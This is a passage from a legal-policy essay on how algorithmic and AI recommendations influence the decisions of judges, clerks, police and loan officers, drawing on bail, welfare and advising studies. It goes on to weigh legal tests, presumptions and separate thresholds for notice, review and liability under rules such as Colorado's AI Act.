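Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The overall override rate was only 18% because the algorithm recommended release in most cases.

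These judges often released defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, but the recommendations still affected their decisions. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, so roughly one in seven defendants close to that score was detained because of the recommendation.

Evaluating the overrides is harder, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of the defendants those judges released to estimate roughly how the whole group would behave. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that judges were not penalized merely for preferring to release more people.

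About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, the judges' choices raised by 2.4 percentage points the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that set a target for overrides would therefore reward or penalise both groups alike. The two groups seem to differ in how they use information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money when setting bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone was arrested for a serious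 violent crime while on pretrial release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

Professionals other than judges also make poor overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm hired worse employees. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) found that staff in a city inspections department overrode two algorithms that predicted better than they did, and that the overrides didn't improve their decisions in other ways.

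### Near-total agreement in Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. People in the third profile were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, and Poland abolished the scheme in 2019.

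Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who reports violence by her partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the system's risk level in 95% of cases. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025.

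Part of the contrast with the American courts comes from how the systems work. A judge has to make a decision with or without a score. In Poland and Spain, the system's answer takes effect unless an official changes it, so an official who is busy or unsure can leave it alone. Spanish officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, so the 95% may include some who thought the level was too high but had no way to record that.

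Neither country's figure comes with a comparison like the one in Dane County, so the system may have had little influence where officials would have reached the same answer without it. But a woman's protection depended on the level VioGén assigned, so that level still mattered legally and practically even when an officer would have chosen the same one.

An official can also control the output by changing the input. Suppose a Polish clerk has decided that a man should get a training course, and knows which answers will put him in the right profile. She records his answers in the most helpful way, and the program assigns that profile. Because she never has to override the program, the records would look like complete deference, although she had made up her mind first.

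### What the software doesn't know

Officials have good reason to depart from an algorithm when they have information it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score before deciding whether the county should investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they couldn't see the correct one. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which apparently helped them notice that something was wrong.

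If the staff had followed every score, the fault would have directly affected their decisions about which families to investigate. This is some evidence that discretion can work as a safeguard, though it doesn't show that staff would catch every kind of error. For example, a score that is wrong because the county has kept more records on poor families might look consistent with those records. Oregon stopped using a similar screening tool in 2022 amid concerns about racial disparities.

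College advisers have even more opportunity to learn things an algorithm can't, because they can ask students directly. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial with 1,037 students at Georgia State University. About half received intensive advising from specially trained advisers, who regularly reviewed their degree plans and could use software that estimated each student's academic risk. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with these students and recorded their own actions, such as correcting a course schedule or sending a student to see an instructor.

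The researchers tested whether advisers used information beyond the data available to an algorithm. For example, two students might have the same grades, test scores and family finances, but an adviser learns that one has just lost her job and talks to her about financial aid. If that conversation affects her later results, they will differ from the other student's in a way that the recorded data can't explain. The researchers found such unexplained differences for several types of intervention. They estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly targeted using information the algorithm didn't have.

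The test can't prove that the advisers used expertise. An intervention that helped everyone equally could produce the same statistical pattern, even if the advisers had chosen students at random. But the advisers' notes support the expertise explanation, since they often mention money problems, career plans and other personal circumstances.

Students in Georgia State's programme were 7 percentage points more likely to graduate within six years. That doesn't show how much the risk estimates influenced the advisers, because the programme combined the software with closer attention from trained staff. The researchers also couldn't calculate an agreement rate, because they didn't have the old risk estimates. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the wider trial with significant positive effects, which suggests that how staff ran the programme mattered a lot.

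### Blame, written reasons and time

An official also has to think about what will happen to her if the decision goes wrong. If a judge releases someone against an algorithm's recommendation and that person commits a serious crime, the judge may have to defend the choice alone. If the algorithm recommended release, some of the blame falls on its designers.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how it calculated risk. A judge who cared only about the prediction would have had no reason to act differently.

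Yet lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the increase came from judges who hadn't been paying attention to the risk levels until the new policy required them to. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff. It even affected decisions about people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can't have learned much from the prediction in these cases, since the defendants were obviously low-risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

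Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. The evidence fits this, though it doesn't measure blame directly. If the explanation is right, the word "deny" on the loan officer's screen may influence her even if she already knows that the score is 41. A lender that wanted to reduce this influence could show the score without a recommendation.

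*Ghosting the Machine* cites research by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges ignored a pretrial tool's recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release partly for this reason and partly because of how it scored people.

Fear of blame doesn't fully explain how often officials follow algorithms. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain, even though release was the riskier choice for them. The law there directed them to release most defendants, and they may have seen many of the recommendations as too harsh. A judge also has more independence than a clerk whose manager can ask why she changed a profile. In its account of the Polish system, Panoptykon mentions clerks' fear of repercussions from their superiors, their lack of time, and their belief that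 the program was objective.

Having to justify an override probably also discourages it. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Judges, who could override the algorithm for any reason, did so in 18%. The two groups had different jobs, so the approval requirement may account for only part of the difference.

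In Virginia, judges must give written reasons when they sentence outside the state's general guidelines, which are separate from the risk score. They stayed within the guidelines in 81.4% of 17,866 cases, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's 2025 annual report. But the requirement can't be very demanding, because the commission couldn't tell what the reason was in about a fifth of the cases with unusually lenient sentences. Sentences may also fall within the guidelines because the commission writes them to reflect how judges sentence. After the guidelines covered robbery again, the share of robbery sentences that fell within them rose sharply, and the commission took this as a sign that the guidelines now matched judges' practice better.

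People with heavy caseloads are tempted to accept the algorithm's recommendation, and Schechtman and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. But time pressure doesn't always lead to deference. Bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually made up their minds beforehand from a written report, yet they often overrode the algorithm. An experienced judge can disagree quickly by relying on habit or a single striking fact in the report, while a clerk may need to investigate before she can justify changing anything.

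| Setting | How often officials departed from the output | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, diversion for nonviolent offenders | 56% of recommendations for diversion | Judges had other aims, such as leniency for the young |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail judges | 18% | Judges could override for any reason |
| Mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers | About 8% | Officers needed a supervisor's approval |
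| Spain, VioGén | 5% | The system's level took effect by default, and officers could only raise it |
| Poland, profiling of unemployed people | 0.58% | Clerks were short of time and feared repercussions |

The table mixes different kinds of decisions, so the gaps between its rows don't measure the effect of any one cause. No study has moved the same officials from a system like Virginia's to one like Poland's.

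### Cases that never reach a judge

None of these override rates covers people whose cases a system settles before an official sees them. Since 2017, for example, Kentucky has let pretrial staff release many people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours without asking a judge, provided that their risk scores are low enough. The judge makes no bail decision in these cases that could count as an override.

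Suppose the police arrest 1,000 people and the programme releases 300 of them. Judges decide the other 700 cases and override the recommendation in 210, or 30%. Before the programme began, judges would have required money bail from 60 of the 300. The programme has changed the outcome for those 60 people, but the 30% override rate doesn't include them because it covers only the cases judges decided.

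Here, removal from the judge's list helps people, whereas for the carpenter removal meant rejection. Researchers could measure the system's effect by having officials review a sample of the removed cases blind, or by comparing those cases with similar ones from before the filter existed.

Screening can also make an algorithm look less influential than it is. If the algorithm settles all the easy cases, the judge sees only the hard ones, where she has more reason to disagree with it. Her override rate would rise even though the algorithm was deciding more cases than before.

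### Reliance over the years

Virginia's judges appeared to use the nonviolent risk score less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges didn't find it useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should ease fears that such tools cause automation bias. Their conclusion is reasonable for judges who can freely ignore a score, but the Virginia finding is weak evidence about officials in general. A clerk who has only ever worked with the program can't return to older methods the way a judge with decades of experience can.

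Experience with bad advice can reduce reliance in other professions too. Raji and Liu cite a study of hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which even a few bad predictions could cause "alert fatigue" among clinicians. A bail judge gets much less feedback. She may hear about a defendant who was released and then reoffended, but she'll never learn that someone she detained would have stayed out of trouble. Over time, she could come to distrust recommendations to release more than recommendations to detain, even if the two are equally accurate.

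Another way to detect long-term reliance is to study what happens after a recommendation is removed. Albright describes a 2024 study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose officers decide whether to release or detain people in immigration cases. After the agency's software stopped recommending release, the release rate fell by 50%, even though officers had been free to make their own decisions all along. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the lost recommendations may not account for the whole fall.

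## Which legal tests would catch the advice that changes decisions?

A legal test of influence can wrongly impose duties when an AI's advice made no difference, or wrongly exempt an organisation when the advice changed the decision. Although lawmakers word their tests in many ways, most resemble one of five kinds. The table compares these with evidence from experiments and workplaces. Here, a decision is wrongly included if the person would have decided the same way without the advice.

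| Test | Decisions it would wrongly include | Decisions it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The output could have influenced the decision | Those where people saw the output and disregarded it, as Pennsylvania's judges did with their sentencing tool | Few, apart from those shaped by habits learned from earlier outputs |
| A reasonable decision maker would think the output important | Those where this person ignored the output or had already made up her mind | Those that turned on wording, order or defaults, which few people would call important |
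| The output was a substantial or principal factor | Those where a hurried officer read only the score, but the file would have led her to the same result | Close cases that a small push tipped, as when biased advice turned hiring professionals against women |
| The decision would have been different without the output | Almost none | Nearly all, if each person has to prove it |
| Influence is presumed if the output came first and matched the decision, unless the organisation rebuts this | Those where the person would have agreed anyway and the organisation can't show it | Those that the output changed without matching, and those where weak evidence is enough for a rebuttal |

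Including the hurried officer is arguably no mistake. The carpenter would have lost his loan anyway, but nobody read his bank statements.

The tests give very different results for the 300 applicants whose officers saw a recommendation to deny. The advice changed the outcome in between 30 and 60 of the 270 denials. A test of capacity to influence covers all 300 decisions, and the presumption covers 270 before any rebuttal. A but-for test covers none if each applicant has only the group statistics as proof.

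The capacity test excludes few outputs, so it misses few of those that change decisions. A lender can apply it in advance by looking at its own screens, but can't use it to tell which outputs will change a decision.

### Small pushes in close cases

A score can change many decisions without being a large part of any of them. Suppose loan officers estimate the risk of default for 1,000 applicants, with estimates spread evenly between 20% and 80%, and deny anyone above 50%. They then start using a score that raises every estimate by three points, so they also deny the 50 applicants whose original estimates were between 47% and 50%. The score supplied only three points of each of those applicants' new estimates, and bank statements and credit history supplied the rest. Under the more lenient of Colorado's two August proposals, the lender could truthfully argue that other factors played a significantly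 larger role.

Something similar seems to happen in courts. Judges in Virginia rejected most recommendations for diversion, so few judges would have called a recommendation the principal basis for a sentence. But the recommendations still affected who went to prison.

A test of substantial influence works better if "substantial" refers to how often the AI's output changes the result, not to how much of the file it makes up. Measuring how often this happens requires looking at more than one decision.

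### Whose idea of importance?

A court could borrow the materiality test from securities law and ask whether a reasonable loan officer would think the score important. The lender can apply this test before anyone decides, and an officer can't defeat it by saying that she ignored the score. But the test assumes a typical reader, and people's reliance on algorithms varies widely. Polish clerks changed fewer than 1% of the profiles their program assigned, while bail judges in one American city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

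People doing the same task can also differ in how much advice influences them. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found, in two studies with 1,925 participants, that advice had more influence on people with a greater "personal fear of invalidity", roughly a fear of being wrong. Their trust in AI didn't explain the difference. A lender is unlikely to know which of its officers have this fear, and an applicant won't know either.

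An average can hide these differences. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health claims, cites research suggesting that people tend either to keep their own estimate or to adopt the adviser's. Suppose a lender denies anyone with a default risk above 52%. Its officers estimate an applicant's risk at 40%, and the system estimates 60%. If every officer moves halfway, they all reach 50% and approve him. If half of them ignore the system and half adopt its figure, he has an even chance of being denied. The average weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, but the advice changes decisions only in the second.

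A test of importance also focuses on the information in the advice, although how the advice is presented may matter more. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it used the same evidence but framed its arguments around their personal circumstances and values. This tailoring raised the share who changed their rankings from 35% to 59%. The researchers detected no change in how correct, intelligent or trustworthy people thought the AI was. A judge looking for an important fact in the tailoring would find none, because it added no facts about the stocks. However, the three stocks were about equally attractive, so the effect might be smaller where one option is clearly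 better.

People can also find advice convincing without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Those who discussed it with ChatGPT found the advice much more convincing than those who talked to another person. But they gave the charity £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The study can't rule out a modest effect. When the AI and human advisers suggested an amount, it was also nearly the same, about £36, so the more convincing adviser had little opportunity to produce a different donation.

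A court could improve the test by considering the typical officer at this lender, with her caseload and the screen she works from, instead of a reasonable officer in general. The court would then need evidence about how that office works.

### Asking the person who decided

Psychologists have for decades doubted people's accounts of what influenced them, so asking the officer, though the obvious way to get that evidence, may not be reliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which something had changed people's behaviour or opinions, and found that people often couldn't identify the cause. It argued that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider might, rather than by observing their own reasoning. Their explanations therefore tend to be right when the real influence is noticeable and plausible,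 and wrong otherwise.

An experiment by Bem and McConnell resembles the loan officer's situation. People wrote essays against their own views and moved toward the position they had argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. An officer who favoured approval until she saw the 41 might similarly remember having doubted the carpenter all along.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of one supporting experiment showed the opposite. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited work in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no research programme was continuing it. In their review *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn still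 say that poor self-knowledge more often comes from much of the mind being inaccessible than from repression.

The word "deny" on a screen is noticeable and a plausible influence, so on Nisbett and Wilson's account an officer might report its effect fairly well. Direct evidence on AI advice is less encouraging. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave people a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five, with advice for or against the sacrifice. When asked later, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

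The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the judgements people said they would have made alone should have been about the same in both groups. Instead, they leaned toward whichever advice people had read. Participants were a little more sceptical about others, and only 67% thought that the others would have made the same judgement without advice. The analysis covered the 767 people, out of 1,851, who correctly identified their adviser and its advice. The study also used an abstract dilemma, which is very different from assessing a loan file.

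Self-reports provide some evidence of influence. The investors who received tailored arguments rated the AI's influence on them at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the others, so as a group they noticed some of the effect. An anonymous staff survey could help a regulator decide which systems to examine. But an officer testifying for her employer has a reason to understate the score's influence, and nobody can observe what she would have decided without seeing it.

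Courts have still accepted decision-makers' testimony that advice did not change their decisions. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, a 2016 decision reproduced by FindLaw, concerns a man who pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". When Loomis later asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge replied that the risk score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

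Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community. The court accepted that the score hadn't been determinative in the case before it, because the trial judge had explained that other factors supported the decision. The judge may well have been right, but most of Krügel's participants also said that the advice had made no difference, even though the study found that it influenced their judgments.

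A judgement that the officer recorded before she saw the score is much better evidence of independent judgement than her later recollection. But the stricter standard that the Colorado Department of Law proposed in August would also accept "other persuasive evidence", which could include her recollection unless the final rule excludes it.

### Agreement, disagreement and "I don't know"

Matches between decisions and recommendations are easier to document than memories, but they overstate influence. In Dane County, the judge's decision agreed with the recommendation roughly 70% of the time even when the judge hadn't seen it, and a test based on matching alone would count those cases. But if the law required each applicant to prove a changed outcome, the lender would win all 270 cases.

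Matching can also understate influence. Suppose an officer plans to lend the carpenter the full $20,000, sees "deny", and compromises on $8,000. Her decision isn't consistent with the recommendation, even though the recommendation reduced his loan by $12,000. The presumption wouldn't apply under either of Colorado's August standards.

Another difficulty with the but-for test is that the officer might not have decided at all without the score. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When they had money at stake, the figure with advice rose only to 7%. An officer who didn't know what to make of four bad months might have asked the carpenter for more documents. To pass a but-for test, the carpenter would have to prove how she would have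 reacted to a contract she never asked to see.

### Authority without scrutiny

Some laws avoid part of this problem by using a test of whether the reviewer had the knowledge, authority and information to decide for herself, but an organisation can meet much of that test with paperwork alone.

Green made the best-known case against relying on human oversight in the public sector. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't judge an algorithm's advice well and correct its mistakes, as the policies expect them to. His evidence includes both police officers who deferred to an algorithm and judges who overrode one, so telling people to use their discretion doesn't solve the problem. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty algorithm look safe. An agency can then adopt a tool it couldn't otherwise defend, and when the tool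 does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who signed off on the decision.

Green criticises the *Loomis* decision for assuming that judges can control how much a risk score influences them. The court allowed judges to use the score provided that they observed certain limits and cautions.

His argument hasn't made the remedy less popular. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. Yet Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

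The EU's AI Act is more demanding, because it requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to understand its limits and override it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that regulators can't observe this ability. They can see that a lender assigned and trained an overseer, but he calls such procedures a poor proxy. He also argues that the ability declines when the system performs well, presumably because the overseer gets little practice at disagreeing. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest, but other evidence supports his point about procedure. The doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and the wrong advice still misled them.

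One reply to Green is that people sometimes oversee algorithms well. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a fault had corrupted, as Green acknowledges. The clinicians who read knee scans did better with the AI than either did alone. People seem to help most when they have information that the software lacks. Green's first claim is therefore too broad if it means that people can never oversee algorithms well. But it took careful studies to show that these people could, which supports his view that agencies should have evidence before they rely on oversight.

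Another reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to have a person decide. Virginia's judges spared young offenders for reasons that a prediction of reoffending leaves out. A loan officer can listen to the carpenter explain his contract, and she can answer for her decision. These are good reasons to employ her, but they don't show that the score didn't influence her.

Business groups are concerned that regulators will treat a reviewer's agreement with the system as negligence. Colorado's August draft rules state that when a human review fully reverses a decision, the reversal indicates that the review was meaningful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the final rules to add that reaching the same conclusion as the system doesn't indicate that the review wasn't meaningful. That request is fair, but reversals aren't reliable evidence of good review either. In the mid-Atlantic city,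 the judges whose overrides made things worse overrode the algorithm about as often as the judges whose overrides helped.

### Test the system, then presume

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. He suggests running experiments before adoption and monitoring overrides afterwards.

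A private lender has no democratic body to approve its software, but it could still have to produce the evidence. Green wants the evidence to determine whether an agency may use a system. A legislature could also use it to decide when duties apply to single decisions:

1. The lender tests how often the output changes its officers' decisions, by withholding it at random from some files. For applications that the system removes, officers review a sample without seeing the scores.
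2. If the effect is above a minimum set by the regulator, or the lender has no adequate test, a court or regulator presumes influence. The presumption covers every adverse decision that the output preceded and matched, and every application that it removed.
3. The lender can rebut the presumption in a particular case with evidence from the time, such as a log showing that the officer never opened the score. Her authority, training and later recollections aren't enough.
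4. If the effect is below the minimum, there is no presumption, but an applicant can still try to prove influence.

The main advantage is that the presumption wouldn't apply to systems people ignore, which might well include Pennsylvania's sentencing tool. For systems that do influence people, it would still cover many decisions that would have been the same anyway, including about 80% to 90% of the denials at the lender with 300 test files. A regulator can use system testing to decide where to apply the presumption, but not to identify the applicants whom the output harmed.

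The lender should also report the effect separately for each kind of recommendation, and for groups chosen before the test, such as people with irregular incomes. A regulator who looked only at how many people had to post bail in Dane County would probably have missed two opposite effects that nearly cancelled out. The lender should repeat the test when it changes the screen, because in Kentucky, adding a recommendation to an unchanged risk level was enough to make judges more lenient.

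Small organisations would struggle to show that a system has little effect. Suppose the minimum effect is five percentage points, and a lender's officers deny 81% of applicants when they see a recommendation to deny and 80% when they don't. With 300 files in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +7 points, so the lender can't rule out an effect above the minimum. With 3,000 files in each group, the interval runs from about −1 to +3 points, which is enough to rule out such an effect.

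A software vendor could reach that number by pooling results from many small lenders. But an office whose staff follow every score could benefit from the results of more careful offices, and the test would again rely on the assumption of a typical reader. A sensible compromise would be to pool results only from offices with similar workloads and screens, and to check each office with a few planted errors.

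European law already has presumptions for cases where evidence is hard to obtain. As Bauer notes, the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, includes rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation. One applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive concerns harm such as injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan.

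### An office has no market price

This proposal resembles the presumption of reliance that US courts use in securities cases. For the lender, the test of the system would replace the evidence about price.

The analogy helps decide who should prove what, but it fails in other ways. A share price combines the judgements of many traders, who can profit by correcting one another's mistakes. If an officer overreacts to a score of 41, nobody makes money by correcting her. The carpenter can try another lender, but that lender may use a similar score.

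Share prices are also public, so experts for either side can run an event study years after a company's statement, using data the company doesn't control. But evidence about what officers do without a score usually exists only if the lender has deliberately collected it, and a lender that expects lawsuits has good reason not to. The Chamber of Commerce already objects that detailed records of human reviews could expose businesses to litigation. A lender with no adequate test should therefore face the presumption, because otherwise its best defence would be to avoid collecting the evidence.

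The most important difference is whether a general effect reaches everyone. If a false statement raises a share price by $2, everyone who buys at that price pays $2 too much, whether or not they read the statement. But if a recommendation raises the denial rate from 80% to 90%, only some applicants lose loans they would otherwise have received, and the test can't identify them.

A court therefore couldn't infer from the test that the recommendation probably changed the carpenter's result, because the chance in the 300-file example is between 11% and 22%. On those figures, a legal presumption that the result changed would probably be false, and its only justification would be that the lender could have kept better records. A presumption that the officer took some account of the recommendation is much easier to defend, because she saw it before she decided and the test shows that such recommendations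 influence decisions in her office.

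## Should review, disclosure and liability share one threshold?

The law should require stronger evidence that an AI score influenced a decision when a mistake about that influence would do more harm. Evidence that a loan officer probably took some account of a score is reason enough to send the applicant a letter about it, but a poor reason to make the lender pay him damages.

### What each mistake costs

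An unnecessary notice costs the lender very little, but it adds to the notices that people don't read. An unnecessary review takes staff time and may delay reviews for people with stronger complaints. A mistaken finding of liability blames someone who isn't at fault and awards money to someone who isn't owed it.

Failing to provide notice, review or damages when they are warranted also causes different harms. Without a notice, the carpenter may never learn that there was a score to challenge. A wrong denial stands if no one reviews it, and he bears a loss that someone else caused if he can't recover damages.

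These costs imply a threshold. Let p be the probability that the advice changed the decision, C the cost of imposing a duty needlessly, and L the net loss from leaving it out when the advice did change the decision. The expected cost of mistakes is (1 − p) × C with the duty and p × L without it, so the duty is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The table uses invented figures for the carpenter's loan, and the last row assumes that the lender was at fault.

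| Consequence | Cost if needless | Loss if wrongly left out | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | $2 | $98 | 2% |
| Review | $40 | $360 | 10% |
| Damages | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |

The last row is the usual civil standard of proof, which treats a wrong payment and a wrong refusal to pay as equally bad. At the lender with 300 test files, the chance that the recommendation changed any one denial was between 11% and 22%. On these figures, everyone turned down after such a recommendation should get a notice and an opportunity for review, but nobody should get damages without further evidence.

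The thresholds needn't rise in this order everywhere. If an insurer wrongly stops paying for a patient's nursing care, a later payment can't restore the weeks of treatment she missed. If $19,960 is at stake and a review still costs $40, the threshold for review falls to 0.2%, well below the 2% for the carpenter's notice. When a decision is hard to undo, slight evidence of influence should be enough to justify a review before the decision takes effect.

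The harm done by a needless notice also varies. If 980 of a lender's 1,000 notices concern scores that made no difference, people may stop reading them and miss the 20 about scores that did. The Supreme Court raised this concern in both *TSC* and *Safeco*. But adding a sentence to a letter that people already receive, such as the federal credit notices that the Colorado General Assembly lets lenders use, creates less clutter than sending a separate notice.

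### The case for a single threshold

A single threshold is simpler. A small lender could train its staff on one test, and a court's ruling about notices would also settle when people can ask for a review.

A shared threshold also gives lenders fewer ways to avoid their obligations. If review had a higher threshold than notice, the lender could tell the carpenter that a score took part in his denial, then refuse to reconsider because the score hadn't mattered enough. He would have trouble disputing that because the lender has the logs.

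Enforcing liability can also depend on disclosure. There has been little litigation over AI in hiring, and experts say one reason may be that many applicants don't know when employers use it, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If the threshold for notice were higher than the one for liability, some people would have a claim without knowing it. This supports keeping the notice threshold low, but it doesn't require the two thresholds to be equal.

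Colorado uses a single test, "materially influence", to determine whether a lender must explain a denial, whether the carpenter can ask for a review, and whether the act's liability rules apply. The drawback is that when a lender tells the carpenter its score materially influenced the denial, it concedes something he might otherwise have to prove in a discrimination case. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the lender to dispute influence at the notice stage, where it ought to matter least. If notices had a lower threshold, the lender would only have to say that the system produced a score and the officer could see it, which concedes almost nothing.

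Separate thresholds for review, disclosure and liability would keep much of the simplicity of a single one, because all three duties can share evidence. The same log of when officers opened the score, and the same test of how often such scores change decisions, could be used for each. The law would require stronger evidence for damages than for a disclosure letter.

### Few large harms or many small ones

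The probability of influence isn't the only thing that matters. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court weighed the chance of a merger against its size, and a legislature could weigh influence against harm in a similar way:

yearly harm = decisions × share the advice changes × share of those changes that are wrong × harm of a wrong change

The next table applies this to two imaginary tools. One advises a bank on mortgages and seldom changes the outcome. The other suggests shifts to the managers of a chain of shops, who often accept them.

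| | Mortgage tool | Scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Decisions the advice changes | 100 (1%) | 80,000 (40%) |
| Wrong changes | 30 (30%) | 24,000 (30%) |
| Harm of each wrong change | $15,000 | $5 |
| Yearly harm | $450,000 | $120,000 |

The scheduling tool changes 800 times as many decisions but does about a quarter of the harm. A law based only on how often advice changes decisions would regulate the wrong tool first. However, this result depends on guesses. If a bad shift costs a worker $20, the scheduling tool's total harm is $480,000, which makes it the more harmful tool. The calculation can distinguish mortgage decisions from meeting-room bookings, but it can't settle close cases.

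It also leaves out the advice's benefits. The mortgage tool improved 70 of the 100 changed decisions, and if each improvement saved $10,000, the $700,000 benefit exceeds the harm. That might be a reason to keep the tool, but the 30 people who wrongly lost a mortgage would still want to know about it.

The sum doesn't show who bears the harm, either. If 24,000 bad shifts a year are spread evenly over 2,000 workers, each gets 12, which is a nuisance. If the same 100 workers get all of them, each gets 240, roughly one every working day, and some will have to quit. The total would also be the same if the tool gave the worst shifts to one ethnic group, so it wouldn't reflect the discrimination. And the formula assigns zero to the case of the officer who stopped reading at the score, because the score didn't change her decision.

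Colorado's act excludes "routine scheduling", but only if it doesn't materially influence matters such as pay or access to a job. This limit is sensible because a scheduling tool can cut someone's hours in half, not just move their shifts around.

### Warnings and reversals in Wisconsin

Courts have begun to use different thresholds for different consequences. In *State v. Loomis*, the sentencing judge said that a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, had only corroborated his other findings. Wisconsin's Supreme Court in effect set two thresholds for such scores. It required written warnings in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score, including that the company keeps its method secret and that the score is based on data about groups. The judge receives these warnings whether or not the score affects the sentence. But an offender who wants a new sentence because of the score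 has to show much more, such as that it determined the sentence.

Wisconsin's highest court made this ruling in July 2016 after full argument, and it binds the state's other courts. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the decision standing without endorsing it. Courts in other states may reason differently.

### A software company in the hiring process

Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

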